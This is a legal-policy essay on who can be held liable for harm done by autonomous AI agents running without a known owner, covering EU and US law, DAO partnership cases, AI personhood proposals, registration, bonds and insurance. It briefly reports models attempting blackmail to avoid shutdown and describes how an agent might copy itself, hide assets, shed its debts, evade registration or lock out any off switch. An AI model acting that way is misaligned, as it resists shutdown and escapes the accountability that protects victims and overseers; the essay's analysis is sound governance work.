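The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A *provider* is a person or company that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A *deployer* is a person or company that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

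The newsletter agent's launcher was probably both. But after the launcher dies or abandons it, the agent may have no deployer, because it is doubtful whether anyone is using it under their authority.

The Act's open-source exemptions rule out other candidates for liability. AI systems released under free and open-source licences fall outside the Act unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice, or are subject to transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. The publisher of a free, open-weight general-purpose model avoids most documentation duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models whose training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The publisher must still have a copyright policy and summarise the model's training data, but neither duty covers what other people do with their copies.

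Someone could therefore build the newsletter agent from a small open-weight model and an open-source harness whose developers had almost no duties under the Act towards the people the agent might harm.

Regulators enforce the Act, which gives victims no general right to compensation. But it can help them indirectly, because the Product Liability Directive requires courts to presume that a product was defective if it broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

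### Hosts and what they know

Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act protects hosts from liability for what their customers store. The protection lasts as long as the host does not know about the illegal content or activity and, for damages claims, is not aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. A host that learns of it must act promptly to remove or disable access to the content. EU countries may not require hosts to monitor everything their customers do.

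A complaint gives the host knowledge if it is precise enough for a careful host to recognise the illegality without detailed legal analysis. A letter from the manufacturer saying only "this is untrue" probably would not be enough, but one with a link to the post, recent audited accounts and proof that the agent's wallet pays rent to the host probably would be. The post is public, so the host could check it without seeing inside a TEE.

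To hold a host liable after it loses the exemption, the manufacturer would still need a claim under national law, such as one for helping to spread a defamatory statement after learning that it was false. The exemption also does not apply when the customer acts under the host's authority or control, so a company could not use it to avoid liability for the acts of its own agents.

The US counterpart, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, protects hosts much more. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court applied this rule even though the victim had told the company about the false posts. The manufacturer's letter could therefore change a host's legal position in Germany without changing it in the United States.

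Section 230 refers to information from another "person or entity", and an AI agent may be neither. A court would probably still protect a host that had no part in writing an agent's post, perhaps by treating the person who launched the agent as the source. The section covers only claims that treat the host as a publisher, so it might not apply if an agent on the host's machine hacked into a hospital's computers. The victim would then have to show that the host had done something wrong. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies were not liable for a terrorist attack merely because they provided an ordinary service to the public and knew that some terrorists used it.

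Under English defamation law, a website operator normally has a defence if somebody else posted the statement. It can lose that defence if the claimant cannot identify the poster, sends a proper complaint, and receives no adequate response. Because whoever launched the AI system was hiding, the manufacturer might have a claim against the social media platform under this rule.

### Funders and token holders

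An agent with its own token may have thousands of backers. The closest legal precedents concern decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which people have sometimes set up partly to leave nobody to sue.

A company, bZeroX LLC, controlled bZx, a service for lending cryptocurrency and trading it with borrowed money, until August 2021, when its founders handed control to the holders of a token. One founder, Kyle Kistner, told users that when regulators asked them to comply, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community".

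The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US financial regulator, sued the DAO's successor, Ooki DAO, for running an illegal trading platform. In June 2023 a judge ruled that Ooki DAO was a "person" under the relevant law, fined it $643,542 and ordered it to shut down its website (CFTC, 2023). The court treated it as an unincorporated association, a group of people without a registered company (Hunton, *CFTC Wins Default Judgment Against Ooki DAO*). In a separate order, the CFTC held the founders, as members, liable for the DAO's debts.

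Nobody defended Ooki DAO in court. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* quotes a lawyer, Jason Civalleri, who thought anyone who appeared for it would have identified themselves as a member and risked personal liability. He also pointed out that a default judgment sets only a limited precedent.

*Sarcuni* arose from a theft in November 2021, when a hacker tricked a bZx developer into opening an infected document, obtained a private key and took about $55 million. bZx called itself non-custodial, but according to the complaint the key gave access to customers' money on two of its three blockchains. Nineteen customers, who had lost $1.7 million between them, sued for negligence, and the judge decided that calling the service non-custodial made no difference on these facts. A court would probably treat a developer similarly if they called an agent autonomous but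 kept a key to its wallet.

In a negligence suit over a crypto hack, the judge let the claim proceed against some of the defendants. The ruling meant that people who held the DAO's voting tokens could be partners, each potentially liable for the whole loss, according to Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack*.

#### Partners who never agreed to be partners

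In California, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, even if they did not intend to. Partners are jointly and severally liable, so a claimant can collect the full amount from any one of them. That partner then has to recover the other partners' shares from them.

In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered whether Lido could be sued. Lido pools customers' ether and earns fees by staking it, which means depositing it to help validate transactions. Andrew Samuels had lost money on about 132 of Lido's tokens and argued that Lido should have registered them as securities. A company called Dolphin asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Lido was only autonomous software. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument because, according to the complaint, Lido made decisions by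 vote, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 people.

Chhabria then considered which of Lido's investors could be partners. The complaint alleged that Paradigm had helped guide Lido's development, that Andreessen Horowitz had bought $70 million of tokens and promised to take part in governance, and that Dragonfly had voted to sell itself more tokens. He kept all three in the case. He dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures because Samuels had alleged little more than that it bought tokens and that Lido valued its expertise.

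The ruling alarmed the cryptocurrency industry. DL News reported a warning that any participation, even a forum post, might make someone liable. That warning seems overstated, since the judge dismissed Robot Ventures from the case even though it had bought tokens. Another concern, in Eric Goldman's blog post *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, is that people who buy tokens later could become liable for earlier wrongs. Chhabria noted that new partners may not be liable for what happened before they joined.

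The judges in *Sarcuni* and *Samuels* were ruling on motions to dismiss, so they had to assume the complaints were true. Law360's *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al* lists news about the case up to January 2025, and no ruling on the merits has been confirmed.

#### Backers of an agent with a token

Most people who bought a token connected with Truth Terminal would not be partners under Chhabria's approach. Buying a token gave nobody a say in what Truth Terminal did, and Andreessen's gift did not make him a co-owner. People who bought a Spore.fun agent's token helped decide whether the agent survived, but only through the token's market price, which is a weak basis for saying they ran a business together.

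A group that votes on an agent's instructions or spending is much more exposed to liability. Suppose the newsletter agent's token holders set its editorial policy by vote and share its income, and a court awards the manufacturer $200,000. An investment fund that held 10 per cent of the tokens and had campaigned for more aggressive reports might have to pay all $200,000. If the other holders were anonymous, the fund might never recover their shares of the award from them.

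Joint and several liability helps a victim who can identify only one member of a group. It also gives large investors a reason either to supervise an agent or, at lower cost, to stay out of its decisions entirely.

Groups can limit this risk by registering as legal entities. Wyoming, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws that limit DAO members' liability, according to Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners*. Registration also gives plaintiffs an entity to sue, although that entity may have no money.

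Courts do not hold investors liable merely because the wrongdoer cannot be identified. In *Risley v. Universal Navigation*, people who had bought scam tokens on a decentralised exchange could not identify the sellers, so they sued the exchange's developers and investors. The court dismissed their claims and compared the case to suing the New York Stock Exchange over a fraud by a company listed there.

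### People who take the profits

Receiving money from an agent can help show that the recipient owns the business. Under California partnership law, a person who receives a share of a business's profits is presumed to be a partner unless the payment is rent, wages or debt repayment. A host that charges a fixed rent is therefore less likely to be treated as a partner than one that takes a percentage of the agent's income.

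A partnership needs at least two persons, and an AI agent is not a person. A lone developer who collects part of each copy's surplus, as Qu and colleagues expect many to do, would therefore be the sole owner of a business. The developer could argue that the payments were only a software licence fee, but that would be hard to defend if the developer had also launched the copies.

Someone who merely benefits from the harm usually owes nothing. For example, a competitor that picked up the manufacturer's lost orders can keep the profit unless it was involved in the false report. But the owner of stolen money can often recover it from whoever received it, unless the recipient gave fair value and did not know it was stolen.

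### Who would pay the manufacturer?

| Defendant | Best legal route | What the manufacturer must prove | Best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | Defamation | Identity, a false and damaging post and, in most places, carelessness | Reasonable checks were in place |
| Author of the harness | Negligence | A duty to prevent this misuse | A stranger chose how to use it |
| Publisher of the model | Negligence | The same | The fault lay in the agent's design |
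| Host | Defamation after a complaint | That it knew and did nothing | Article 6 or Section 230 |
| Voting token holders | Partnership | That they helped to run a business for profit | They only held tokens |
| Recipient of profits | Ownership of the business | A share in profits, not a fixed fee | It was rent or a licence fee |

In the original example, the newsletter agent has no token, and nobody is known to receive its profits. The developers of its software and the publisher of its model have strong defences, and so does the host until it receives a convincing complaint. The launcher is the remaining possible defendant, but a claim against the launcher can fail in three ways.

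A court may find no one liable. If the agent published in England after its launcher had died, the manufacturer would have no defamation claim against the estate, and a negligence claim for lost orders would probably fail. There could also be no one liable if the launcher were alive but had taken sensible precautions.

The liable party may be impossible to find. The manufacturer could ask a court to make the platform disclose the launcher's email address or login records, which would help if the launcher had been careless about concealing them. The manufacturer could also sue without finding the launcher, as LCX did when it sued its hackers. Lido did not respond to Samuels's complaint, so the judge let him serve it by other means, and *Notice of Court Order and First Amended Complaint in Samuels v. Lido DAO* appeared on Lido's forum. But Samuels was also suing investment firms with known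 addresses. If the manufacturer won a judgment against an unknown launcher, it could collect only whatever money it could seize.

The liable party may also be unable to pay. After the bZx theft, the DAO gave some victims tokens that it promised to buy back gradually. The complaint in *Sarcuni* alleged that full repayment would take thousands of years. The newsletter agent has a few thousand dollars in its wallet, and its launcher may have little more.

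The Product Liability Directive lets EU countries use compensation schemes when nobody is liable under it, or when those who are liable are insolvent or no longer exist. Countries do not have to set up such schemes, and the schemes would cover only the kinds of damage in the directive, so the manufacturer would again receive nothing.

A rough calculation shows how these failures combine. Suppose the manufacturer has lost $200,000 and there is an 80 per cent chance that the launcher is legally liable, a 25 per cent chance of finding them, and a 50 per cent chance that they can pay in full. Suppose also that these chances are independent and that a launcher who cannot pay in full pays nothing. The expected recovery is:

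$$0.8 \times 0.25 \times 0.5 \times \$200{,}000 = \$20{,}000$$

The case is not worth bringing if it would cost more than the victim can expect to recover. Making launchers always liable by law would raise that amount only to $25,000. Ensuring that they could always pay would raise it to $40,000, and ensuring that victims could always find them would raise it to $80,000.

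## Could the system itself be made to answer?

If the manufacturer cannot find whoever launched the newsletter agent, and everyone else has a good defence, it may want to sue the agent itself, which wrote the false post and has a few thousand dollars in its wallet. A court would reject the claim today because software is not a legal person. But legislatures have given that status to other things without minds, most obviously companies, and some scholars want them to do something similar for AI.

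### What legal personality consists of

Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes two theories of legal personality. On the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything to which the law gives rights or duties, so almost anything could be one. The bundle theory treats personality as a cluster of separate elements, and an entity can have some of them without the rest. Four matter most for an AI agent:

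- *Owning*: the coins in the newsletter agent's wallet would legally belong to the agent, so its creditors could claim them.
- *Making contracts*: the host could hold the agent to its lease, and the agent could hold the host to it.
- *Being sued*: the manufacturer could name the agent as a defendant and win a judgment against it.
- *Suing*: the agent could claim money from a subscriber who had not paid, or damages from a host that switched it off.

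A campaign like Truth Terminal's seeks full legal personhood, but the manufacturer needs only a defendant with property it can collect from. Letting the agent sue could even make it harder to stop, because it could then sue a hosting company for shutting it down. Hosts currently face little risk of that from an anonymous customer.

Some people object that software cannot have legal duties because it lacks consciousness or free will. In *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, Waltermann (2021) replies that people make the law and can attach duties to whatever they like. She also doubts that humans control their own actions as fully as they believe, citing experiments in which brain activity preceded the conscious intention to move, but her first point doesn't depend on this. She accepts that being able to give software duties is not a reason to do it.

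### Slaves, surrender and ships

Roman law had to deal with business managers who made their own decisions but were not legal persons. Heine and Quintavalla, in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, describe how masters put slaves in charge of shops and ships. At first, a supplier who contracted with a slave could sue neither the slave nor the master, so suppliers were reluctant to deal with slaves.

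Roman magistrates gradually introduced six remedies against masters for deals made by their slaves. A master was liable in full if he had put the slave in charge of a ship or another business, or had ordered or approved the particular deal. Otherwise his liability was usually limited to the *peculium*, a separate fund that the slave managed but the master legally owned. Creditors could also claim what the master had gained from a deal. If he knew that the slave was trading with the fund, he had to share its stock with the other creditors and could not pay himself first.

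The newsletter agent's wallet resembles a peculium, and Heine and Quintavalla think limiting an AI's liability to a set amount is a sensible place to start. They do not treat Roman law as a model to copy, because slaves were people who could think and feel, and the rules served the commercial interests of their masters and the people who traded with them.

A supplier could ask how much was in the fund before giving a slave credit, but the manufacturer never chose to deal with the newsletter agent. For wrongs such as theft, Roman law used *noxal liability*, under which the master could pay the damages or surrender the slave to the victim. If he had sold the slave in the meantime, the claim was against the new master. Surrendering a program would achieve little if other copies were still running, and an ownerless program has no master to hand it over.

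A court can arrest a ship even when its owner is unknown. An officer detains the ship in port, and an owner who wants it back usually has to come forward and provide security for the claim. If nobody does, the court can sell the ship and pay the creditors. In *The China* (1868), the US Supreme Court held that a ship, which has no rights of its own, was liable for a collision caused by a legally required pilot, even though the ship's owner was not at fault.

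Arresting a ship stops it and gives the court something to sell. A ship is in one place, is worth a lot and has to enter ports, whereas the machine an AI agent runs on usually belongs to a host who may have done nothing wrong, and the agent's coins may be beyond a court's reach.

### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in 2014 that existing law already lets a program control a legal person. His method uses a limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners, called members, do not normally have to pay its debts. A person forms an LLC as its only member and adopts an operating agreement, the contract that sets the company's internal rules. The agreement commits the company to following a particular program's decisions. The person then withdraws, leaving the program in control of a company that can own property, make contracts and appear in court.

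Many American statutes dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a certain period. Bayern thinks an operating agreement can sometimes override this rule, but other lawyers doubt courts would allow it.

Lynn LoPucki replied in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that such companies are possible and dangerous. He expected them to be most successful in crime, because nobody can imprison a program. Governments often do not know who controls the companies they register. A company can also move its registration to a more lenient jurisdiction, and jurisdictions that compete for registrations have little reason to be strict.

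If the newsletter agent controlled a company of this kind, the manufacturer would know whom to sue and where to send the papers. But the company might have no money, and a judge would have no director to summon.

### Electronic persons and limited personality

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they cause. The same resolution suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, which could have paid for that damage. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and the Commission never proposed such a status. In 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

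Qu and colleagues discuss a narrower status for self-sovereign agents, without human-like rights. A court could hear claims against an agent, fine it and order it to stop an activity, and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond (money set aside in advance to pay claims). Qu and colleagues want enforceable duties to attach to the agent's assets, so that a court could freeze or seize those assets. People who made the agent's release possible or profited from it would remain liable for the rest, especially if they had left out required safeguards.

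A bond would suit the manufacturer well in theory, but somebody has to collect it before the agent starts running. The newsletter agent never posted one, and nobody can now ask its launcher to do so.

### Rights as a safety measure

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) for letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. They are concerned about highly capable AI whose goals conflict with those of humans. If humans can switch such a system off or take everything it has at any time, it has little to lose by attacking first. Humans know this, so they also have a reason to strike first. Both sides would be better off at peace than in conflict, but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

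Trade could change this if both sides expected it to continue. Suppose trade is worth \$10 a week to an AI system, which values each week at 98 per cent of the week before. All its trade, present and future, is then worth:

$$\frac{\$10}{1-0.98} = \$500$$

An attack that would gain the system \$300 is not worthwhile for it, but one that would gain it \$600 is. Rights therefore protect least reliably against the most powerful systems, which could gain the most from an attack.

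Salib and Goldstein's argument for AI rights does not depend on AI having feelings. Those rights would do little for victims unless they came with duties to pay compensation.

### The Algorithmic Corporation

*How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, proposes a new kind of company with both rights and duties, the Algorithmic Corporation or "A-corp". Humans would own it and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

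They start from the premise that it may be hard to say which AI caused a harm. They imagine a household that asks an AI assistant to speed up its internet connection. The assistant creates seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies, and at some point one of them connects to a defence contractor's network. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist.

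Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that would help. *Thin identity* links each action to a human who may have to answer for it. *Thick identity* picks out a lasting AI actor with consistent goals, so that a penalty falls on whatever caused the harm and gives it a reason to behave differently.

A-corps would provide thin identity through a public register of their human owners. For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on financial incentives. The AI system managing an A-corp would hold its main digital key and could give other programs limited powers, such as permission to spend up to \$100. The law would treat anything done with a valid key as the A-corp's own act, even if a subordinate program had exceeded its instructions. If the manager gave wide powers to a program with different goals, that program could waste the A-corp's money or make it liable for damages.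 Managers would therefore have reason to be careful, and A-corps with careless managers would tend to run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with stable goals.

This prediction concerns a kind of company that does not yet exist, and it holds only if AI systems respond to penalties. Heine and Quintavalla think that penalties aimed at the AI itself would be useless. Arbel and colleagues reply that penalties can work on a system that fears nothing, as long as it pursues goals and can recognise that it needs money and computing power to achieve them. They mention experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. These experiments are some evidence that models react to an immediate threat, but they do not show that an agent would give up income today to avoid paying damages next year.

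An A-corp's owner could also weaken the incentive by taking all the profit, which would leave the AI with nothing to lose. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might let the AI spend some of the profit on its own goals, like a salary.

The newsletter agent could not qualify as an A-corp while its launcher remained anonymous. The proposal would be more useful for an agent whose known owner dies. The heirs would inherit the company, and victims could use the register to find out where to start.

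### Would humans hide behind it?

The most common objection to legal personality for AI is that people would use it to avoid liability. A developer could put a dangerous agent in a separate company, collect the profits and tell victims to sue the agent.

Waltermann answers that several parties can be jointly liable for the same harm, as they can under the Principles of European Tort Law, a set of non-binding model rules. Adding the newsletter agent as a defendant would not by itself release whoever launched it from liability.

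The danger comes mainly from limited liability. Arbel and colleagues want A-corp owners to have it, partly to encourage people to use the form. Owners could lose what they had invested but usually not their other assets. They would still be liable for their own negligence, and a court could make them pay the company's debts ("pierce the veil") if they had used the company for fraud or given it far too little money. Arbel and colleagues say they would accept stricter rules if experience showed they were needed.

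Limited liability is easier to justify when the creditor chose to deal with the company. A bank can refuse to lend to an A-corp that has only \$5,000, but the manufacturer had no such choice. A legislature could limit owners' liability for contracts and leave them fully liable for harm to strangers, although fewer people would then register.

### An agent with little to lose

A judgment against an agent is worth no more than what the agent has. This also affects how careful it will be. Learned Hand's test compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. An agent that cares only about its own money would count the loss only up to the value of its assets, $W$. It would take a precaution costing $B$ only if:

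$$B < P \times \min(L, W)$$

Suppose checking its reports against company records would cost the newsletter agent \$300 and remove a 2 per cent chance of a \$100,000 loss, the same figures as for the launcher's precaution. Hand's test would require the check. But if the agent has only \$5,000, its expected loss from skipping the check is \$100, so it would skip it.

Proponents reply that the law can require insurance or a bond. In this example, a bond of slightly more than \$15,000 would make the check worthwhile even if the agent had no other money. But it would cover only about 15 per cent of the victim's loss, so a bond large enough to make an agent careful may be far too small to compensate victims.

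### Leaving the debts behind

Human owners already divide businesses to protect assets. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi alleged that the owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two taxis and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that this was not enough to make the owner personally liable.

An agent could do the same more cheaply. If it divided \$20,000 equally among ten companies, each would risk only \$2,000, and a 2 per cent chance of a ruinous judgment would cost each an expected \$40. Arbel and colleagues reply that registration fees and minimum capital would discourage this, and that a business split into many companies is awkward to run. Requiring a full bond from every company would make the reply much stronger.

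An agent could also escape registration by sending its coins to a new wallet, starting an unregistered copy of itself and abandoning the company with its debts. Courts can cancel transfers made to cheat creditors, and a blockchain may show where the coins went, but someone still has to recover them. The copy could not easily take a bank balance, a licence or a good reputation with it. Registration is therefore most effective for agents that keep most of their wealth in forms they cannot copy or send to a wallet.

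### A named defendant can keep running

If the manufacturer wins its case and the court dissolves the newsletter agent's company, the program can still go on publishing, because it does not need a company to run. Hu and Rong's incapacitation gap applies here to the system itself, which people can identify but not stop.

Arbel and colleagues reply that an agent cannot act without computing power, and that the law can take away the money that pays for it. This would work if the money were in a bank, or if hosts refused customers whose companies had been dissolved, but not against an agent that held bitcoin and rented from a host that did not vet its customers. Qu and colleagues expect controls on cloud companies and platforms to make self-sovereign agents less common without eliminating them.

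Legal personality can still help indirectly. A judgment against a named company gives banks, exchanges and hosts a clear reason to stop dealing with it, and they would not have to decide for themselves whether the manufacturer was telling the truth.

### Why would an agent outside the law register?

An agent that already holds money and rents a machine can operate without legal status, but it would gain some practical benefits from having it. It could open a bank account, sue customers who did not pay, and sell to businesses that need a proper invoice. Customers might also pay more if they knew they could get their money back. The agent sami, which lost most of its sources of income when platforms banned or restricted it, might have found more work with a recognised identity, provided it did the work well.

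Registering makes an agent's property easier to seize. An honest agent that put \$20,000 into a registered company, and had a 2 per cent chance each year of losing it all in court, would face an expected cost of \$400 a year, or about \$8 a week. A few new customers could cover that. An agent that made its money by fraud would expect to lose everything quickly, so it would not register. A voluntary register would therefore mostly attract the agents that cause the least trouble.

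Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would not be enough. A pedestrian does not choose which AI-driven car hits them, some agents will lie about who they are, and some customers prefer not to know. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require AI agents to register before taking significant actions in public, and require businesses to check that they had. A business that failed to check could become jointly liable for the harm. They also describe a lighter version limited to high-risk areas such as finance and healthcare.

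An agent might get around the ownership rule by paying someone to pose as its owner. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform where agents can already hire people for physical tasks. A hired owner with no money would meet the registration requirement, but victims could recover little unless the law also required a bond.

### States that refuse AI personality

While scholars debate these designs, several American states have moved to rule them out. Idaho acted first, in 2022. Deseret News reported that its bill aimed to stop people from using legal rights for animals or natural objects to protect the environment; AI was not the main concern. Liebman writes that the bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots.

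Under the resulting law, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, AI "shall not be granted personhood" in the state. The law does not affect the status of companies and other entities that Idaho recognised before July 2022. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, plants, land, weather or astronomical objects. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has asked a court to declare the Utah law unconstitutional, according to *Utah Court Case Over State Law Regarding “Personhood” for Nonhuman Intelligences*.

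Since 2022, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills that deny AI personhood, declare AI non-conscious or do something related, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The survey lists four that passed, in Idaho, Utah, North Dakota and Tennessee. But Liebman explains that North Dakota's legislators removed the ban on AI personhood before passing their bill, which now only defines the word "person".

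Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities" and bar them from every form of legal personality. *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood* (Terjesen and Ryall, April 2026), an opinion piece in favour of such laws, lists similar bills in Pennsylvania, Oklahoma, Missouri, South Carolina and Washington.

Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that one reason for these bills is the fear that companies would use legal personhood for AI to evade responsibility. The survey gives much the same answer as Waltermann, and adds that a ban on AI liability does not make any company more accountable. It also criticises legislators for trying to settle by statute whether AI can be conscious, which experts dispute.

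It is unclear whether the bans would prevent a program from controlling an ordinary company. In Bayern's scheme the legal person is the LLC, not the program, and neither Idaho's law nor Utah's specifies who or what must make a company's decisions. Linda Halsey, whose article Liebman cites, argues that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because it conflicts with the status of corporations that AI operates.

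These laws would make little difference to the newsletter agent. A court in Utah could not treat the agent as the owner of its coins, but the agent could still spend them because it has the key.

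## Can answerability and a means of stopping be secured before release?

Before the newsletter agent had its own key, its launcher had to rent a machine from a host and get a social media account from a platform. The host or the platform could first have required a name, a deposit or an off switch. Several proposals would make suppliers set such conditions, or would build the conditions into the technology. Most of them suit launchers who want to cooperate, so their effectiveness depends largely on how easily an unwilling launcher could get around them.

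### Identifiers for running systems

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. The ID would combine a unique identifier with information for people who deal with the instance, such as its past incidents, the company running it or, where the stakes are high, its user. Some of this information could be visible only to the authorities. If an instance started others, their IDs could link back to it, which would help an investigator trace a fifth-generation copy to the original instance.

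An attacker could alter an AI system's ID in transit, forge one in someone else's name, or attach a genuine one to a different system. Encryption and digital signatures prevent much of this, but the recipient still has to trust whoever wrote the ID. When a company runs the system, the company writes the ID, but a launcher who runs an open-weight model on a rented machine could write a misleading one or leave it out.

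Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments for now. A payment service might slow down agents that have no ID, but Chan and colleagues think services should still admit these agents. The newsletter agent's launcher could therefore ignore the scheme with little consequence.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) concentrates on identity binding, which means checking the identity of a person or company and tying it to an agent, much as a vehicle registry ties a licence plate to a driver. The name can stay private with a trusted intermediary, who could reveal it for a court case. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a prototype that checks the operator's biometrics, such as a fingerprint, and uses cryptographic proofs to show that nobody has swapped the agent's code.

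Some identifiers prove only that an agent is the same one that acted before. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent on a public blockchain that signs every change to its state with its own key. Since 2 August 2026, nobody, including whoever deployed it, has been able to change the rules it runs under. Anyone who has the key can act as the agent. Its signatures do not identify a human operator, so a victim could prove which agent was responsible and still have nobody to sue.

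### A named person for every agent

Hadfield (2024) bases her proposal in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* on the rules for companies. A new business has to register its name, its address and someone who will accept a lawsuit. Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, would require AI agents that trade online to register too, and would require anyone who deals with an agent to check its registration. An identified person or business would be legally responsible for each agent. She thinks legislators may also have to make agents directly liable and require them to have enough assets to pay damages.

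Hadfield expects courts to struggle under existing law to hold people responsible for an agent's unforeseeable actions. A clear rule making the registered person responsible would avoid that difficulty. Legislators would also have to decide what counts as one agent when software can copy itself, but she points out that the law often draws artificial boundaries of this kind.

The duty to check is the most useful part against a launcher who hides, because it falls on people other than the launcher. The host, the platform and the subscribers all dealt with the newsletter agent, though the manufacturer never did. If every host refused unregistered agents, the newsletter agent would have nowhere to run. But a host may not be able to tell that a paying customer is running an agent, and the agent would need only one host that didn't check.

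In response to the case of MJ Rathbun, whose operator never gave a name, the physician and bioethicist Adam Schiavi made a similar proposal in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*. Each agent would have a "human-of-record", a publicly named person who authorises a defined range of actions, answers for the agent even when it exceeds that range, and has an absolute right to pause it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) recommends that organisations designate a human owner for every AI identity they use.

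Someone who sealed an agent's only key inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and kept no other access cannot use a right to pause it. A better rule would require the owner to demonstrate a working off switch before release. Keeping the owner's name confidential, as identity binding allows, would also be safer than a public register, which would expose owners to harassment.

The United States had no federal law on AI identity in April 2026, according to *AI Identity* (2026), which also found no technical standard that covered the whole process of delegating tasks to agents.

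### Know Your Agent and ERC-8004

"Know your customer" rules require banks to verify their customers' identities, and "Know Your Agent" extends the idea to software. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, argues that financial markets need a way to establish who authorised an agent's action and what limits applied, and to reconstruct the action afterwards. In conventional finance, an agent already has to go through account opening and identity checks, but on a blockchain it needs only a wallet. Someone unwilling to go through those checks would therefore launch an agent on a blockchain.

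Hu and Rong use "Know Your Agent" to mean something weaker, a wallet-based identifier that may be traceable only to a blockchain address. A company could truthfully say it knows its agents in this sense without knowing anyone a victim could sue.

ERC-8004, a draft standard for Ethereum, sets up three public registries to identify agents, collect feedback about them, and record checks on their work. Hu and Rong write that the standard makes unidentified action impossible, but they accept that such standards govern only the agents that enter them. Ethereum will still process a payment from an unregistered wallet.

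Allen and colleagues add that recording a claim on a blockchain does not make it accurate. A bad reputation also forms too late to protect the first victims, and an anonymous operator can escape it by starting again with a new wallet. Customers might respond by hiring only agents with long records, which would put trustworthy new agents at a disadvantage.

### Identity checks on people who buy computing power

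In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies, and foreign resellers of their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers by collecting details such as names, addresses and means of payment. The companies would also have to report foreign customers who trained certain powerful AI models. The reporting duty came from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, while the identity checks rested mainly on an older order from January 2021. No final rule is known to have followed, so the checks appear to remain a proposal.

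Such a rule would give investigators a name and make the machine easier to find, so it would narrow both gaps for agents on ordinary clouds. But an American launcher would not face the check, and a foreign one could use a provider with no American connection or a computer at home. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) points to Venice.ai, which accepts cryptocurrency for the use of open-weight models and requires no account. A check on whoever rents the machine would also miss a launcher who paid somebody else to rent it.

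Identity checks may work better against agents that copy themselves. Allen and colleagues cite research in which models managed many of the separate steps of replication, such as starting cloud servers, but had particular trouble with identity verification. Newer models may do better, or may pay people to pass the checks for them. An agent that breaks into other people's machines, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, avoids the checks.

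### Deposits and compulsory insurance

A deposit can help a victim even if nobody learns the launcher's name. Suppose every host required each new agent to place $20,000 with an independent body, which would return it a year after the agent stopped if nobody had made a claim. The manufacturer, which lost $200,000, could then recover a tenth of its loss. Someone would still have to decide whether the report was false, because a smart contract holding the deposit could not judge a defamation case.

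Insurance could cover a much larger loss for a smaller initial payment. It would also give the insurer a financial reason to supervise the agent. The insurer could demand to know who owns the agent, test the off switch every few months and charge more if the agent could copy itself. If the insurer cancelled the policy, hosts would have a simple reason to stop serving the agent.

Premiums would also make it harder for an agent to cover its costs. For a 2 per cent yearly chance of a $100,000 loss, an insurer might charge $2,500, which is the expected loss plus $500 for the insurer's costs. The agent in the earlier break-even example had $4.57 a day left after paying for its model, or about $1,670 a year, so it could not afford the policy. If the estimate of the risk is right, that agent was profitable only because other people were bearing the cost of its mistakes.

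An unwilling launcher would go uninsured, as some drivers do. In Britain, motor insurers fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. A similar fund for agents, paid for by a levy on hosts and insurers, could compensate the manufacturer even if nobody found the launcher. But careful owners would pay for the harm careless ones cause, and the fund would not stop the agent from running.

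### Agents that expire

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, warned in The Atlantic in 2024 that people would start agents and then forget about them. He suggested that agents should wind down after a certain time, number of actions or amount of impact, depending on their original purpose.

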